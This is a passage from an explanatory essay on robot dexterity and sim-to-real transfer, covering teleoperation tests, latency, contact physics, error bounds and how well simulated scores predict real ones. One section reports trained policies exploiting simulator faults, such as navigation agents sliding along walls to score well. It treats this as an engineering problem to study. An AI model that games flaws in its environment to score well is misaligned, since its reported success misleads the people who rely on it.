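Other 2026 projects try to make touch easier to transfer. *TactileLab* (2026) focuses on simulating shear, the sideways stretching that precedes a slip. *Tactile Sim2Real without Tactile Simulation via Bottlenecked Latent Reconstruction* (2026) tries to avoid simulating the sensor. In *The science of human touch*, Maiolino (2025) doubts that simulation can be enough, because people explore by pressing, sliding and adjusting their fingers, and a robot that rarely touches anything can't learn to do this. But a simulated hand can also practise pressing and sliding, so the objection depends on how faithfully the simulator responds.

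### The teleoperation test

The strongest reply to Brooks is that people can already do a great deal with existing robots. If an operator can fold a sheet through a robot's cameras and grippers, that hardware is good enough for folding sheets, so when the robot's own policy fails at the task, the problem is the policy. Similarly, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence believe that a lack of intelligence, rather than their hardware, has held robots back, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

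The test can put a number on the hardware's share of the blame. Let h be the operator's success rate, p the policy's, and b the best rate that any controller could reach with the same hardware. The policy's failures then have two parts:

1 − p = (1 − b) + (b − p)

Let p be the policy's success rate, h the success rate of a human operating the same robot, and b the rate the best possible controller would reach on that hardware. The hardware then causes failures in 1 − b of all attempts, and the policy in b − p. Nobody knows b, but it must be at least h, because the operator has already reached h. The hardware therefore accounts for at most 1 − h, and the policy for at least h − p. If the operator succeeds 95% of the time and the policy 50%, the policy accounts for at least 45 of the 50 lost percentage points.

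The test is fair only if the operator has the same information as the policy. Brooks notes that operators can often see the robot and the objects directly, which gives them a better view than the robot's cameras. Some also feel resistance through the arms they are holding. A failed test proves little, because the hardware may be inadequate, but the controls may also be clumsy or the operator unpracticed.

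Surgeons can do delicate work with little sense of touch. They have performed millions of operations with Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robots, which for more than two decades gave them a magnified three-dimensional view but almost no feeling of force. They learned to judge the pull on a thread by how the thread and tissue deformed. The company added force feedback in 2024 and reported that surgeons using it put less force on tissue. But surgeons train for years, their instruments are built for a narrow set of movements, and assistants handle whatever the robot can't.

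### The Robot Olympics

The household challenges that Benjie Holson published in 2025 come close to a direct test of Brooks's argument. Holson works with Brooks, who cites the challenges as examples of what humanoids can't do. According to Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, robots at the time lacked force feedback at the wrists, fine control of the fingers, a sense of touch and precision better than one to three centimetres. Most of the 15 tasks needed at least one of these. To pass a task, a robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had, and it had to succeed only once in an uncut video.

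Three months later, a robot with simple two-finger grippers had done most of these tasks. In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), it went through a self-closing door, opened a lock with a key, turned a sock inside out and washed a greasy pan. Most tasks took less than nine hours of new recordings. The policies succeeded in 52% of trials on average and completed 72% of the steps, so they often did most of a task before failing.

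The policies learned from teleoperated demonstrations, so operators had already done these tasks with the same grippers. If the operators succeeded 90% of the time, which is only an assumption, the hardware would explain at most 10 of the 48 points that the policies lost. In a second comparison that doesn't need this assumption, Physical Intelligence trained a standard vision-language model on the new recordings, without the company's earlier robot training. That model completed 9% of the steps and never finished a task. With the same recordings for each task, earlier training on robot data raised the success rate from zero to 52%.

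A robot has also done the task in Brooks's own example. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), which appeared three months before Brooks's essay, describes a two-armed robot that struck a match and lit a candle with plain grippers. The robot had 40 seconds, a little longer than the woman with numbed fingertips took to light her match. Its task may have been easier in one respect, because it began by picking up a match and a matchbox, while the woman had to get her match out of a full box.

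The robots turned the key and spread the peanut butter without force sensors. Holson explains in Scientific American that a camera on the wrist records the rubber fingers bending, the knife flexing and the bread squashing, and the policy infers the force from the images. This is a crude sense of touch, but it is close to what a GelSight sensor does with a camera behind its pad.

A developer who relies on cameras avoids the shortage of touch hardware and doesn't have to simulate a touch sensor, but still has to simulate soft contact. If the simulated rubber, knife and bread don't deform correctly, the policy will learn the wrong connection between appearance and force.

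Brooks can fairly answer that a robot that fails half the time isn't dexterous enough to deploy. Holson agrees that reliability and safety are now the main bottleneck, and says that a different table, sock or lighting could make a policy fail. The results did shorten his forecast for home robots, from at least 15 years away to at least six. But a person operating the robot can do most of the tasks that it still does unreliably on its own, so the remaining problem is mostly one of policies and data.

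### What operators can't do either

Two of Holson's five hardest tasks were beyond the robot's hardware. One was to hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, and Physical Intelligence believed its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The other was to peel an orange without tools, which the robot managed only by breaking the rules and using a metal tool. In both cases, a modest hardware change would help more than further training. The company planned to make its next gripper narrower, so the sleeve problem, at least, came from a design choice it could correct.

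Robots have a more basic difficulty with tasks that a camera can't see. People find their keys in a pocket by touch, and Holson says that roboticists don't yet know how a robot will do this. Brooks gives two more examples, grasping unseen objects and handling several small objects in one hand. An operator with only a video feed would probably fail at these tasks too. If so, nobody could record demonstrations of them, and the shortage of hardware would cause a shortage of data.

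But the hand may be limited mainly by how hard it is to control. Holson worked on a robot with a 22-joint hand on one arm and a large two-finger gripper on the other. The hand was so hard to control that Holson used the gripper for most teleoperated tasks. Most operators can't control 22 joints at once, but a policy that practises in simulation doesn't need an operator. OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn a block this way without demonstrations. Simulation may therefore help most with complicated hands that people can't teleoperate well, if it can also supply the touch readings those hands need.

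### Speed, force and delay

People who describe a robot's body as too limited may mean its sensor bandwidth (the amount of information a sensor delivers each second), its latency (the delay before the robot responds to that information), or the speed and force of its motors. A robot can be excellent in one of these respects and still fail because of another.

Ace, a table-tennis robot from Sony AI, won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both matches against professionals, according to Walia (2026) in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* puts the robot's total delay at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. The table below shows what happens during various delays to a ball flying at a steady 20 metres a second and a glass falling freely from a robot's grip.

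| Delay | Distance the ball travels | Distance the glass falls |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.4 m | 2 mm |
| 100 ms | 2 m | 5 cm |
| 230 ms | 4.6 m | 26 cm |
| 300 ms | 6 m | 44 cm |

The table is 2.74 metres long, so the ball crosses it in 137 milliseconds. A player with a delay of 230 milliseconds has to predict the shot before the opponent hits it, while Ace can react to the ball after it is hit. Ace then has about 117 milliseconds to move, so its fast sensing is useful only if its arm is fast too. To shift the racket half a metre from rest in that time, the arm would have to accelerate it at about 73 metres per second squared, or seven and a half times gravity.

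The robot also needs the right information. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* describes nine cameras that locate the ball and three units that measure its spin, which affects how it bounces. Those units steer mirrors and telephoto lenses to keep the ball in view. Looking closely at the right spot matters more here than the total amount of data. Touch matters very little, because the ball stays on the racket for only about a thousandth of a second, too short for the robot to react.

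Ace's style of play required low latency. But the professionals beat Ace even though it reacted 11 times faster than they could, so something other than its reaction time must have held it back.

A racing drone shows the difference between a sensor's rate and its delay more clearly. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Its camera took 30 images a second, while the pilots saw 120. But Swift responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for the pilots. The shorter delay seems to have more than made up for the slower camera, although Swift also had a motion sensor that measured accelerations the pilots couldn't feel.

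Household tasks are much less sensitive to delay. The policy that Black and colleagues tested issues a command every 20 milliseconds, but the model needs about 97 milliseconds to compute its next plan, and the network adds another 10 to 20. Many robots simply stop and wait. Black and colleagues had the robot keep moving and compute the next plan at the same time. The inference delay in steps is

d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

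where δ is the time the model needs, Δt is the time between commands, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a total delay of 120 milliseconds, d is 6. The first six commands of the new plan will be out of date before it is ready, so the algorithm fixes them to the ones that the robot is already carrying out. It then fills in the rest so that the movement continues smoothly, and new camera images can change the later commands more than the earlier ones.

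Black and colleagues ran 480 trials on six tasks, including folding clothes and plugging in a network cable. With this method, adding up to 200 milliseconds of delay didn't slow the robot, while a robot that stopped and waited got steadily slower as the delay grew. The method also addresses part of Brooks's complaint that policies learn the wrong thing, because the robot follows a one-second plan and revises it as it goes.

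*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines the inference delay in a similar way and leaves out the time the sensors take, so the full delay is longer. The delay hardly matters when a robot is folding a shirt, but it does when a glass slips, because a freely falling glass drops almost half a metre in 300 milliseconds. Even a touch sensor that detected the slip at once would not help if the robot could no longer change its next 300 milliseconds of movement. Better touch sensors therefore need a faster control loop close to the hand. Maiolino's group is working on this with soft hands that tighten their grip locally instead of waiting for a central command.

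The difficulty with robotic touch is making sensors that cover the whole hand and survive use. Bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit. If 200 sensing points each reported three forces and three torques 50 times a second, at 16 bits per number, they would produce just under one million bits a second. An uncompressed video stream of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second carries 221 million.

### Hands that last

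Brooks's points about force and durability are the hardest to answer with better policies. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work. The two-finger gripper, which dates from the 1960s, is still the most common robot hand, and one manufacturer, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties.

Jointed fingers are hard to make strong because powerful motors don't fit inside them. Designers often put the motors further up the arm and pull the fingers with cables, as Tesla does in its Optimus humanoid. Holson found it hard to keep the cables of an earlier hand at the right tension. Housework also exposes hands to water, grease and soap, and Holson suggests that anyone attempting the wet tasks will need splash-resistant hands or plenty of spares.

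Touch sensors make the hand more fragile. Holson says they are more expensive and delicate than cameras, and far less developed. According to Chung and colleagues, sensors that measure force directly usually fit only on the fingertips, magnetic skins cover more of the hand but with less detail, and camera-based pads are bulky. Sensors that combine several methods need a lot of wiring and calibration.

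Brooks reports that a Sawyer robot that left an Oregon factory in late 2025 had worked for 35,236 hours. A hand that lasted that long and grasped once every ten seconds would close about 12.7 million times. Independent figures on how long today's humanoid hands last are hard to find. Brooks also complains that humanoid makers' videos still show mostly slow pinch grasps.

Simulators can help design a stronger hand, but they can't easily show how long it will last. A simulated cable doesn't stretch or fray unless someone has measured how the real one does and written that into the model. Developers have to get those measurements from a real hand, which takes months to wear out at normal speed. As the hand wears, it also becomes less like the model its policy was trained on.

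## How simulator errors reach the real robot

A worn cable is one of many differences between a real robot and its simulated copy. Some differences do no harm because the policy corrects for them as it moves, but others make the robot drop a mug despite a good grasp. An error's size often matters less than whether it grows from one step to the next and whether training rewarded the policy for relying on it.

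### Contact and friction

Two rigid bodies in contact can stick, slide or separate. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual laws. The bodies can push on each other but not pull, and the friction between them can't exceed μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force pressing them together. Below that limit the contact sticks, and at the limit it can slide. Each state has its own equations of motion, so a tiny change in force can abruptly switch the system from one set to another.

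Suppose a gripper lifts a 300-gram mug by pressing on it from both sides with a force N. The mug stays in the gripper if

2μN ≥ mg

where mg, the mug's weight, is 2.94 newtons. With μ at 0.50 in the simulator, a policy that presses with 3 newtons can hold up to 3.00 newtons and lifts the mug. If the real value is 0.48, the fingers can hold only 2.88 newtons and the mug slips out. An error of 4% in one number has changed a lift into a drop. A policy that pressed with 5 newtons would have lifted the mug in both worlds, so the same error can be harmless or fatal depending on how close the policy works to the limit.

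Physics engines also change the laws themselves. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, explain that no known algorithm solves the exact laws efficiently in every case. Engines therefore use approximations, each with a visible side effect:

| Approximation | What the engine gains | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a term that couples sliding to the pressing force | A problem that standard methods solve reliably | A box pushed across a table rises off it as it slides |
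| Softening the contact | Exactly one solution | A pen held between two fingers slips down, however hard they press |
| Replacing the round limit on friction with a pyramid | A solution always exists, and some solvers can find it exactly | Friction depends on the direction of sliding |

MuJoCo and Drake, another robotics simulator, use the first two. PhysX, the engine behind NVIDIA's Isaac simulators, uses the pyramid. A four-sided pyramid can make friction up to 41% stronger in one direction than in another.

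Beker and colleagues recommend the softened laws for reinforcement learning, where speed matters most, and the exact laws for grasping and for moving objects within the hand. Training a robot hand by reinforcement learning requires both speed and accuracy. Walking is less affected, because a foot that creeps by a fraction of a millimetre before the next step rarely makes the robot fall.

Even the exact laws don't always give one answer. When a box rests on four corners, its weight can be divided among them in several ways that produce the same motion, and the details of the solver determine which one the simulator computes. *Experimental Validation of Contact Dynamics for In-Hand Manipulation* (2017) compared simulated contacts with measured ones and found that the forces at individual contacts were wrong, although the total force on the object was about right. A simulator can therefore move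 an object correctly and still give a policy the wrong touch readings.

The engine also has to find where bodies touch before it can compute contact forces. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which was right in every test. Sharp edges are especially difficult, which is a problem for robots that handle boxes, keys and plugs.

### Soft objects and fluids

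A simulator can describe a rigid mug's position and orientation with six numbers. A towel or a plush toy can bend at any point, so the simulator has to track hundreds or thousands of points and needs values for the stiffness of the material between them.

Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, tried to reproduce three real tasks in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab. They built a rope as a chain of rigid links, but left out the task with a plush sloth because they could not make it deform realistically without the simulation becoming unstable. They then built their own simulator, which treats each soft object as a dense web of masses and springs. When they used a single stiffness for the whole object instead of fitting each spring individually, the sloth's limbs no longer went into the box and the rope missed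 the clip that the robot was threading it through.

Turbulent flow is chaotic, so two runs that start almost identically soon look different. Even with better measurements and a perfect model, a simulator could not predict a particular splash. A robot that pours a glass of water may not need that prediction, because it can watch the level rise and stop in time, as long as the simulator gets the average flow roughly right. A fast drone is less able to avoid the problem, because the air pushes on it throughout the flight.

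### Motors, gears and delay

Most simulators model a motor as delivering torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Aljalbout and colleagues list ways real motors fall short: they take time to respond, they don't respond to very small commands, and their gears have play, so the motor turns slightly before the joint does. Half a degree of play at the shoulder lets a hand 60 centimetres away move by about five millimetres, enough to miss a socket. Manufacturers also build filters and safety limits into their motor controllers and often don't let customers inspect them.

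The battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of current, so a humanoid may have the least torque available at the moment it jumps. Simulators rarely model this voltage drop, because it also depends on the battery's temperature and age.

Delay causes a different kind of failure. A policy might use camera images to measure how far the robot's hand is from a target and, 50 times a second, command a move that removes half of that distance. With no delay, the error almost disappears within ten steps. If the images are two steps old, the hand still settles. At three steps, or 60 milliseconds, the policy keeps correcting an error it has already removed, so the hand overshoots and each swing is larger than the last. A developer who trained the policy in a simulator without delay would not see this problem until the policy ran on the real arm.

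### Camera images and missing clutter

A rendered image can look realistic to a person and still mislead a policy. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed their scenes from phone video, but the robot's camera was a different make and recorded slightly different colours. Without a colour correction, a policy trained on real images pushed a T-shaped block differently in simulation. The physics had not changed, but the wrong colours led the policy to issue different commands, which moved the block to a place it would not otherwise have reached.

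Real lenses also produce flare and coloured fringes, and many sensors record an image line by line, which distorts fast movements. Depth cameras, which measure distance instead of colour, usually have a smaller reality gap, so many developers prefer them. But they have faults too, such as missing data around the edges of objects.

Simulated rooms also tend to be too tidy. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, developers use clean layouts and simple shapes to save computation, and simulated people usually follow fixed patterns. A policy trained to fetch a cup from an empty counter may never have seen one behind a cereal box, with a cable across it and a child reaching for it. Clutter affects both what the robot can see and what it will touch. More accurate physics would not help, because the missing objects were never in the scene.

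### How small errors add up

Suppose that at each step the real robot has a probability of at most e of departing from what the simulator predicts. A wrong image counts as a departure if it changes the command. Now picture a simulated trial and a real one running side by side, matched so that they stay identical whenever they can. After H steps they are still identical with a probability of at least (1 − e)^H. If they are identical, both succeed or both fail, so the two success rates can differ by at most

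1 − (1 − e)^H

With e = 0.001 and H = 300, the limit is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percentage points. A policy that issues 50 commands a second takes 300 steps in only six seconds. The table shows how the limit grows with task length.

| Length of task | e = 0.0001 | e = 0.001 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds (300 steps) | 3 points | 26 points | 95 points |
| 20 seconds (1,000 steps) | 10 points | 63 points | 100 points |
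| 1 minute (3,000 steps) | 26 points | 95 points | 100 points |

To guarantee a difference of at most five points over 300 steps, the simulator could depart from reality only about once in 5,850 steps.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves this formula. The proof tracks the overlap between the two worlds, meaning the probability that their predictions have in common, and shows that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of it. Older proofs added up the errors, which gives 30 points for the six-second task and a meaningless 300 points for the one-minute task.

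They also show that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because in some cases the difference equals the bound. A gripper might never jam in the simulator, but have a 0.001 probability of jamming at each step on the real robot and be unable to free itself. If nothing else goes wrong, the policy succeeds in 100% of simulated trials and 74% of real trials of 300 steps.

But most differences do less harm than a permanent jam. The bound describes the worst case, in which every departure ruins the trial, so the policy may still succeed even when the bound is large.

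For continuous motion, the bound is often useless. If the simulated hand stops at 100.0 millimetres and the real one at 100.1, the formula counts the two states as completely different. Small mismatches like this happen at almost every step, so e is close to 1 and the bound guarantees only that the success rates differ by at most 100 percentage points. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) points out that this way of comparing predictions gives the same maximum difference whether they are a tiny distance or a metre apart.

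They measure the distance between the predictions instead. Let Δ be the largest error that the simulator makes in one step, and let K be the factor by which a step can stretch an existing difference between two states. After n steps, the error is at most

Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

If K is below 1, each step shrinks the old errors, and the total never exceeds Δ / (1 − K). If K is above 1, each step magnifies them. The results for an error of 0.1 millimetres per step are very different:

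| Stretching factor K | Largest possible error after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 millimetre |
| 1 | 30 millimetres |
| 1.02 | 1.9 metres |

Two policies in the same simulator can have different values of K, because K depends on how the policy responds to an error as well as on the physics.

### Why feedback lets some policies succeed

Feedback can bring K below 1. For example, a robot hand might have to move one metre with a motor that covers only 95% of each commanded distance. If the policy issues the whole movement as one command, the hand stops five centimetres short. With the same simulator error about the motor, a policy that checks the remaining distance after each movement and commands half of it brings the hand within 1.6 millimetres after ten commands, compared with 1.0 millimetre for a perfect motor.

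Feedback also lets walking policies tolerate small errors. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the same effect in controllers that plan ahead with a simulator instead of learning. Some make a new plan up to 1,000 times a second, which leaves little time for errors to grow.

Some researchers now build this property into training. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains a policy together with a mathematical check that nearby movements get closer over time. The check tolerates limited simulator errors. In a test with a four-legged robot doing a handstand in wind, this policy kept the robot within its permitted area, while the comparison policies let it drift out.

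Such guarantees hold only while the simulator's errors are small enough. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) shows that differences between simulation and reality reduce the margin by which a policy corrects its errors. The real robot settles close to its target if some margin remains, but otherwise good behaviour in the simulator does not guarantee good behaviour on the real robot.

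Feedback also can't undo some events, such as a glass breaking, even though it can correct a hand that is two millimetres off course. One way to cope is to slow down before contact. *An Adaptive Framework for Reliable Trajectory Following in Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2021) notes that minor changes to a contact model can produce very different predictions from the same starting point, so its robot predicts only roughly where contact will happen and switches to a more cautious controller there.

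Another way is to choose movements that make precise contact unnecessary. *Physics-Informed Eikonal Caging for Whole-Arm Manipulation Planning* (2026) made plans with simplified physics and ran them in MuJoCo, whose physics is more detailed. Plans that pushed an object mainly at one point often failed because the object turned or slid away. Plans in which the arm surrounded the object still worked, even when the planner's model of the object's shape was slightly wrong. The test compared one simulator with another, so it doesn't show how often the method works on a real arm.

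### How optimization finds a simulator's mistakes

The errors described so far do harm by chance. Training makes the problem worse because it searches for behaviours that score well, including some that do so only because the simulator is wrong about them.

Suppose a developer compares 1,000 behaviours that would all do equally well on a real robot. The simulator's score for each one is wrong by a random amount, typically five points (one standard deviation). The behaviour with the highest simulated score will look about 16 points better than it is. With only ten behaviours, it would look about eight points better. A learning algorithm tries far more than 1,000 behaviours, so it has many chances to find a large error.

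Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy in the simulator falls short of the best possible real policy by at most twice the bound for a single policy. The bound doubles because the simulator's score may be too low for the policy that is really best and too high for the one selected. In the six-second example, the loss could reach 52 points.

In a well-documented case involving navigation rather than object handling, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, trained nine agents in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. When a simulated robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as characters do in many video games. The agents learned to exploit this by driving into obstacles and sliding around them. Habitat recorded each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through a wall, so some paths came out shorter than the shortest route a real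 robot could take.

Nearly all the agents reached their goals almost every time in the simulator, which let them slide along walls. Their success rates varied widely on a real wheeled robot, which stopped when it touched a wall. Turning off sliding in the simulator was the main change that made simulated scores a much better guide to real ones.

The sliding clearly distorted the test, but its effect on training is less certain. Of the three agents that navigated with a colour camera, the one trained with sliding did best on the real robot. It scored 0.61 on a measure of success that rewards short paths, compared with 0.44 and 0.33 for the two trained without sliding. Those two had also trained with random errors in their movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, but it does show that a policy can exploit a simulator fault and still learn something useful.

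Kadian and colleagues mention two older examples. A program that evolved simulated creatures to move quickly produced tall ones that fell over and somersaulted, and OpenAI's hide-and-seek players found that they could "surf" on top of obstacles. Both behaviours are easy to spot on video, but a simulated robot hand that grips a little too well is much harder to notice. Abuelsamen found that papers on robot hands rarely report how deeply the simulated fingers sink into the object, and that those that do report it don't measure it in the physics that produced the movement. A grasp that depends on the fingers overlapping the object could therefore look like a success.

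Developers can fix a simulator fault once they find it, but they won't find it by looking at a high simulated score. Kadian and colleagues discovered that the sliding mattered by investigating why their real results differed from the simulated ones.

### What simulated experience can't reveal

A simulator with no faults in its equations would still lack facts that nobody had put into it. Let θ be something about the real world, such as the friction of a particular kitchen floor. Let D be all the measurements and records that the developer used to build the simulator, and S the experience that a policy gathers inside it. Since S can depend on θ only through D,

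I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. This is the data processing inequality from information theory. A million years of practice can't reveal more about that floor than the developer's measurements did.

The same applies to a family that keeps its sharp knives in the drawer by the sink. A developer can fill a simulated kitchen with likely arrangements drawn from photographs or a language model, but these arrangements also come from records of the real world. Those records describe what many households do, so the developer can't learn from them where this family keeps its knives.

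Practice can still turn known rules into skill, as it does for walking robots. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. This was possible because the rules of Go describe the game completely. A simulated board behaves exactly like a wooden one, so e is zero and training has no errors to exploit. Robot simulators do have errors, so a surprising movement that works in one may be a real discovery or may only exploit an error, and only a test on the real robot can settle which.

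Domain randomization doesn't remove the limit. A policy trained with it can adapt to a slippery floor, but the information about that floor comes from the real robot's foot. This adaptation works only for properties the developer thought to vary. If no simulated floor was sticky, the policy has had no practice recognizing one.

### Fitting the simulator to a real robot

Developers can add the missing information by measuring the real system. In the usual method, system identification, they record what the robot or object does, run the same movement in the simulator, and adjust the simulator's parameters until the two agree. If x_t is the measured state and x̂_t(θ) the simulated one, they look for the parameters θ that minimize

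Σ ‖x_t − x̂_t(θ)‖²

over the recordings. They then retrain the policy, test it on the robot and repeat.

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, tried this with a very simple object. They used 550 recorded tosses of a ten-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table to fit the friction, stiffness and damping in three simulators. They also had a direct measurement of the friction from tilting the surface. The table of friction values adds the angle at which a cube with each value would start to slide down a tray.

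| | Friction | Cube starts to slide at | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cube | 0.18 | 10° | – |
| Drake | 0.10 | 6° | 1.4 cm |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 12° | 2.5 cm |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 20° | 1.5 cm |

All three simulators reproduced the tosses fairly well, but with very different friction values. MuJoCo came closest to the measured friction but had the largest position error, while Bullet used twice the real friction and was among the most accurate. The fitted values evidently compensate for other flaws in each simulator. They work for predicting more tosses but can fail in a new situation. On a tray tilted by 15 degrees, the real cube would slide, while Bullet's fitted cube would stay still.

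Simulators are much harder to fit to complete robots. Acosta and colleagues also compared Drake and MuJoCo with recordings of 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They looked at only the 50 milliseconds around each landing, because over a longer period errors in the model of the robot's springs and joints would have hidden the effects of impact. Many different simulator settings fitted the landings about equally well, so the recordings could not determine the true values. Fully identifying the robot's parameters was too complex to be feasible.

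When no setting of the parameters fits, a developer can train a neural network to predict the simulator's errors and use its output to correct them. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a network that adds the air forces missing from the simulation of a fast drone. The correction's quality depends on the recordings used to train the network, and a policy that learns to fly faster may leave the range they cover.

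Retraining creates the same problem for any fitted simulator, because the new policy visits situations that the old one never reached. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that further gains must come from better ways of fitting the simulator, since the error bounds are already tight. Its method accounts for the policies that will use the simulator.

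Fitting a simulator can take much less real work than recording demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues needed only a phone scan and one video of a person handling each soft object, plus one workspace scan per task. But their simulator ran at 5 to 30 frames a second on one graphics processor, far too slow for training that simulates thousands of robots at once. Kadian and colleagues scanned each layout of their test room in about ten minutes, but then ran the real robot for 40.5 hours to find which simulator settings were right.

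More varied surroundings also require more measurements. Friction depends on both surfaces in contact, so a kitchen with 200 objects and 20 surfaces has up to 4,000 friction values, and more if some of the surfaces are wet. Parts wear and batteries age, so some measurements need repeating. A developer can avoid most of this work by measuring only the values that determine whether the robot succeeds, but identifying those values requires trials on the real robot.

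## How well simulated scores predict real performance

Even after fitting a simulator as well as the measurements allow, a developer needs to check whether its scores can be trusted. The most direct check is to run the same policies in the simulator and on real robots. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with robot arms that pick things up and put them down. The simulated and real scores are usually correlated, but this helps a developer less than one would expect from the published figures.

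### Two measures of agreement

Most of these studies report the Pearson correlation coefficient, r. Let R_i be the real score of policy i, S_i its simulated score, and R̄ and S̄ the averages over all the policies. Then

r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √(Σ(R_i − R̄)² × Σ(S_i − S̄)²)

An r of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means they have no linear relationship. The line can have any upward slope, so a simulator that gives every policy half its real success rate still has an r of 1. A high r therefore doesn't mean the simulated success rates are right.

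The other common measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), gives more weight to ranking mistakes between policies whose real scores are further apart. For each policy, the developer finds the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and records the largest gap between its real score and theirs. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies, so a simulator that ranks every policy correctly has an MMRV of zero.

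Consider three policies with these success rates:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 45% |
| C | 20% | 10% |

In this example, r is 733 / √(867 × 717), or about 0.93, but a developer who trusted the simulator would choose B, which scores ten points lower than A on the real robot. Because the simulator ranks A and B in the wrong order, each has a violation of ten points. C has none, so MMRV, the average of the three violations, is 6.7 points.

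The high correlation comes almost entirely from policy C. Without it, r is −1, because the simulator ranks the two remaining policies in the wrong order. Including one weak policy can therefore make a simulator look accurate even if it misranks the two good policies a developer usually has to choose between.

### Copying the real scene

SIMPLER, published in 2024, influenced the design of later work. It tuned a simulated arm to match a real one and pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that SIMPLER was the first to show that a simulator could evaluate manipulation policies meant for real arms, but that its scores don't correlate strongly with the real performance of recent general-purpose policies. The pasted background also requires a fixed camera, but most of these policies use a camera on the robot's moving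 wrist.

PolaRiS rebuilds the whole scene in three dimensions instead. A user films the scene for two to five minutes, and software uses Gaussian splatting to turn the video into a cloud of small coloured discs that it can draw from any angle. The software also extracts solid surfaces for the physics simulator, and a generative model builds the movable objects from a few photographs. Each new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

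Jain and colleagues copied six real scenes this way, with tasks such as putting food in a bowl and stacking blocks on a tray. They tested four types of vision-language-action policy, including π0 and π0.5. Each policy made 20 attempts per task on the real arm and 50 in the simulator, with credit for partial progress. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 over the six scenes, with a low of 0.81. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with the policies' scores in RoboArena, a network of laboratories that test one another's policies.

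To get these figures, the developers first trained each policy briefly on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes. The correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately without this training, and it fell again when there was too much. The simulator therefore scores a slightly altered copy of the policy that the developer would put on a real robot.

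To find out why the extra training was necessary, they tested one policy with either the images or the arm's movement simulated and the other left real. When the policy saw real images but the arm moved as the simulator predicted, performance did not drop. When it saw simulated images and the arm moved normally, performance dropped by about 25% across three tasks. For these tasks, small faults in the simulated images reduced performance more than faults in the simulated physics.

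That result probably depends on the choice of tasks. All six tasks involved rigid objects and movements that didn't need much precision, and the policies commanded joint positions. Policies that command joint speeds were harder to simulate, because small errors in speed add up to a growing error in position. Jain and colleagues warn that soft objects and complex contact remain difficult to simulate, and that PolaRiS doesn't entirely replace real tests.

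Zhang and colleagues showed that simulation can be used to test how policies handle soft objects. Their simulator's scores for ropes and plush toys correlated strongly with real ones, but only after they fitted individual springs. GSWorld, another simulator from 2025, also uses Gaussian splatting. Jain and colleagues point out that both projects tested single-task policies in scenes that had appeared in their training. Predicting how a general-purpose policy will perform in an unfamiliar room is harder.

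### Many scenes or many tasks

A developer may care more about a robot's average performance across many homes than its performance in one room. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) introduced more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes for this purpose, which were not meant to match particular real rooms. The paper compared simulated scores for picking up objects with the results of 752 real picking trials from RoboArena. The correlation between the scores was 0.96, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.98. For opening and closing drawers and doors, the correlations were also positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

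This suggests that a simulator can predict average performance without copying a scene exactly. But the manipulation tests covered only three models from the π family and some simpler single-task policies, so the 0.96 figure may be based on only a handful of policies.

The simulated comparison of π0 and the newer π0.5 also depended on how the researchers worded the instruction, which has nothing to do with physics. π0 scored within 1% of π0.5 when the wording was common in the data both had trained on, but the gap was 14% with other wordings.

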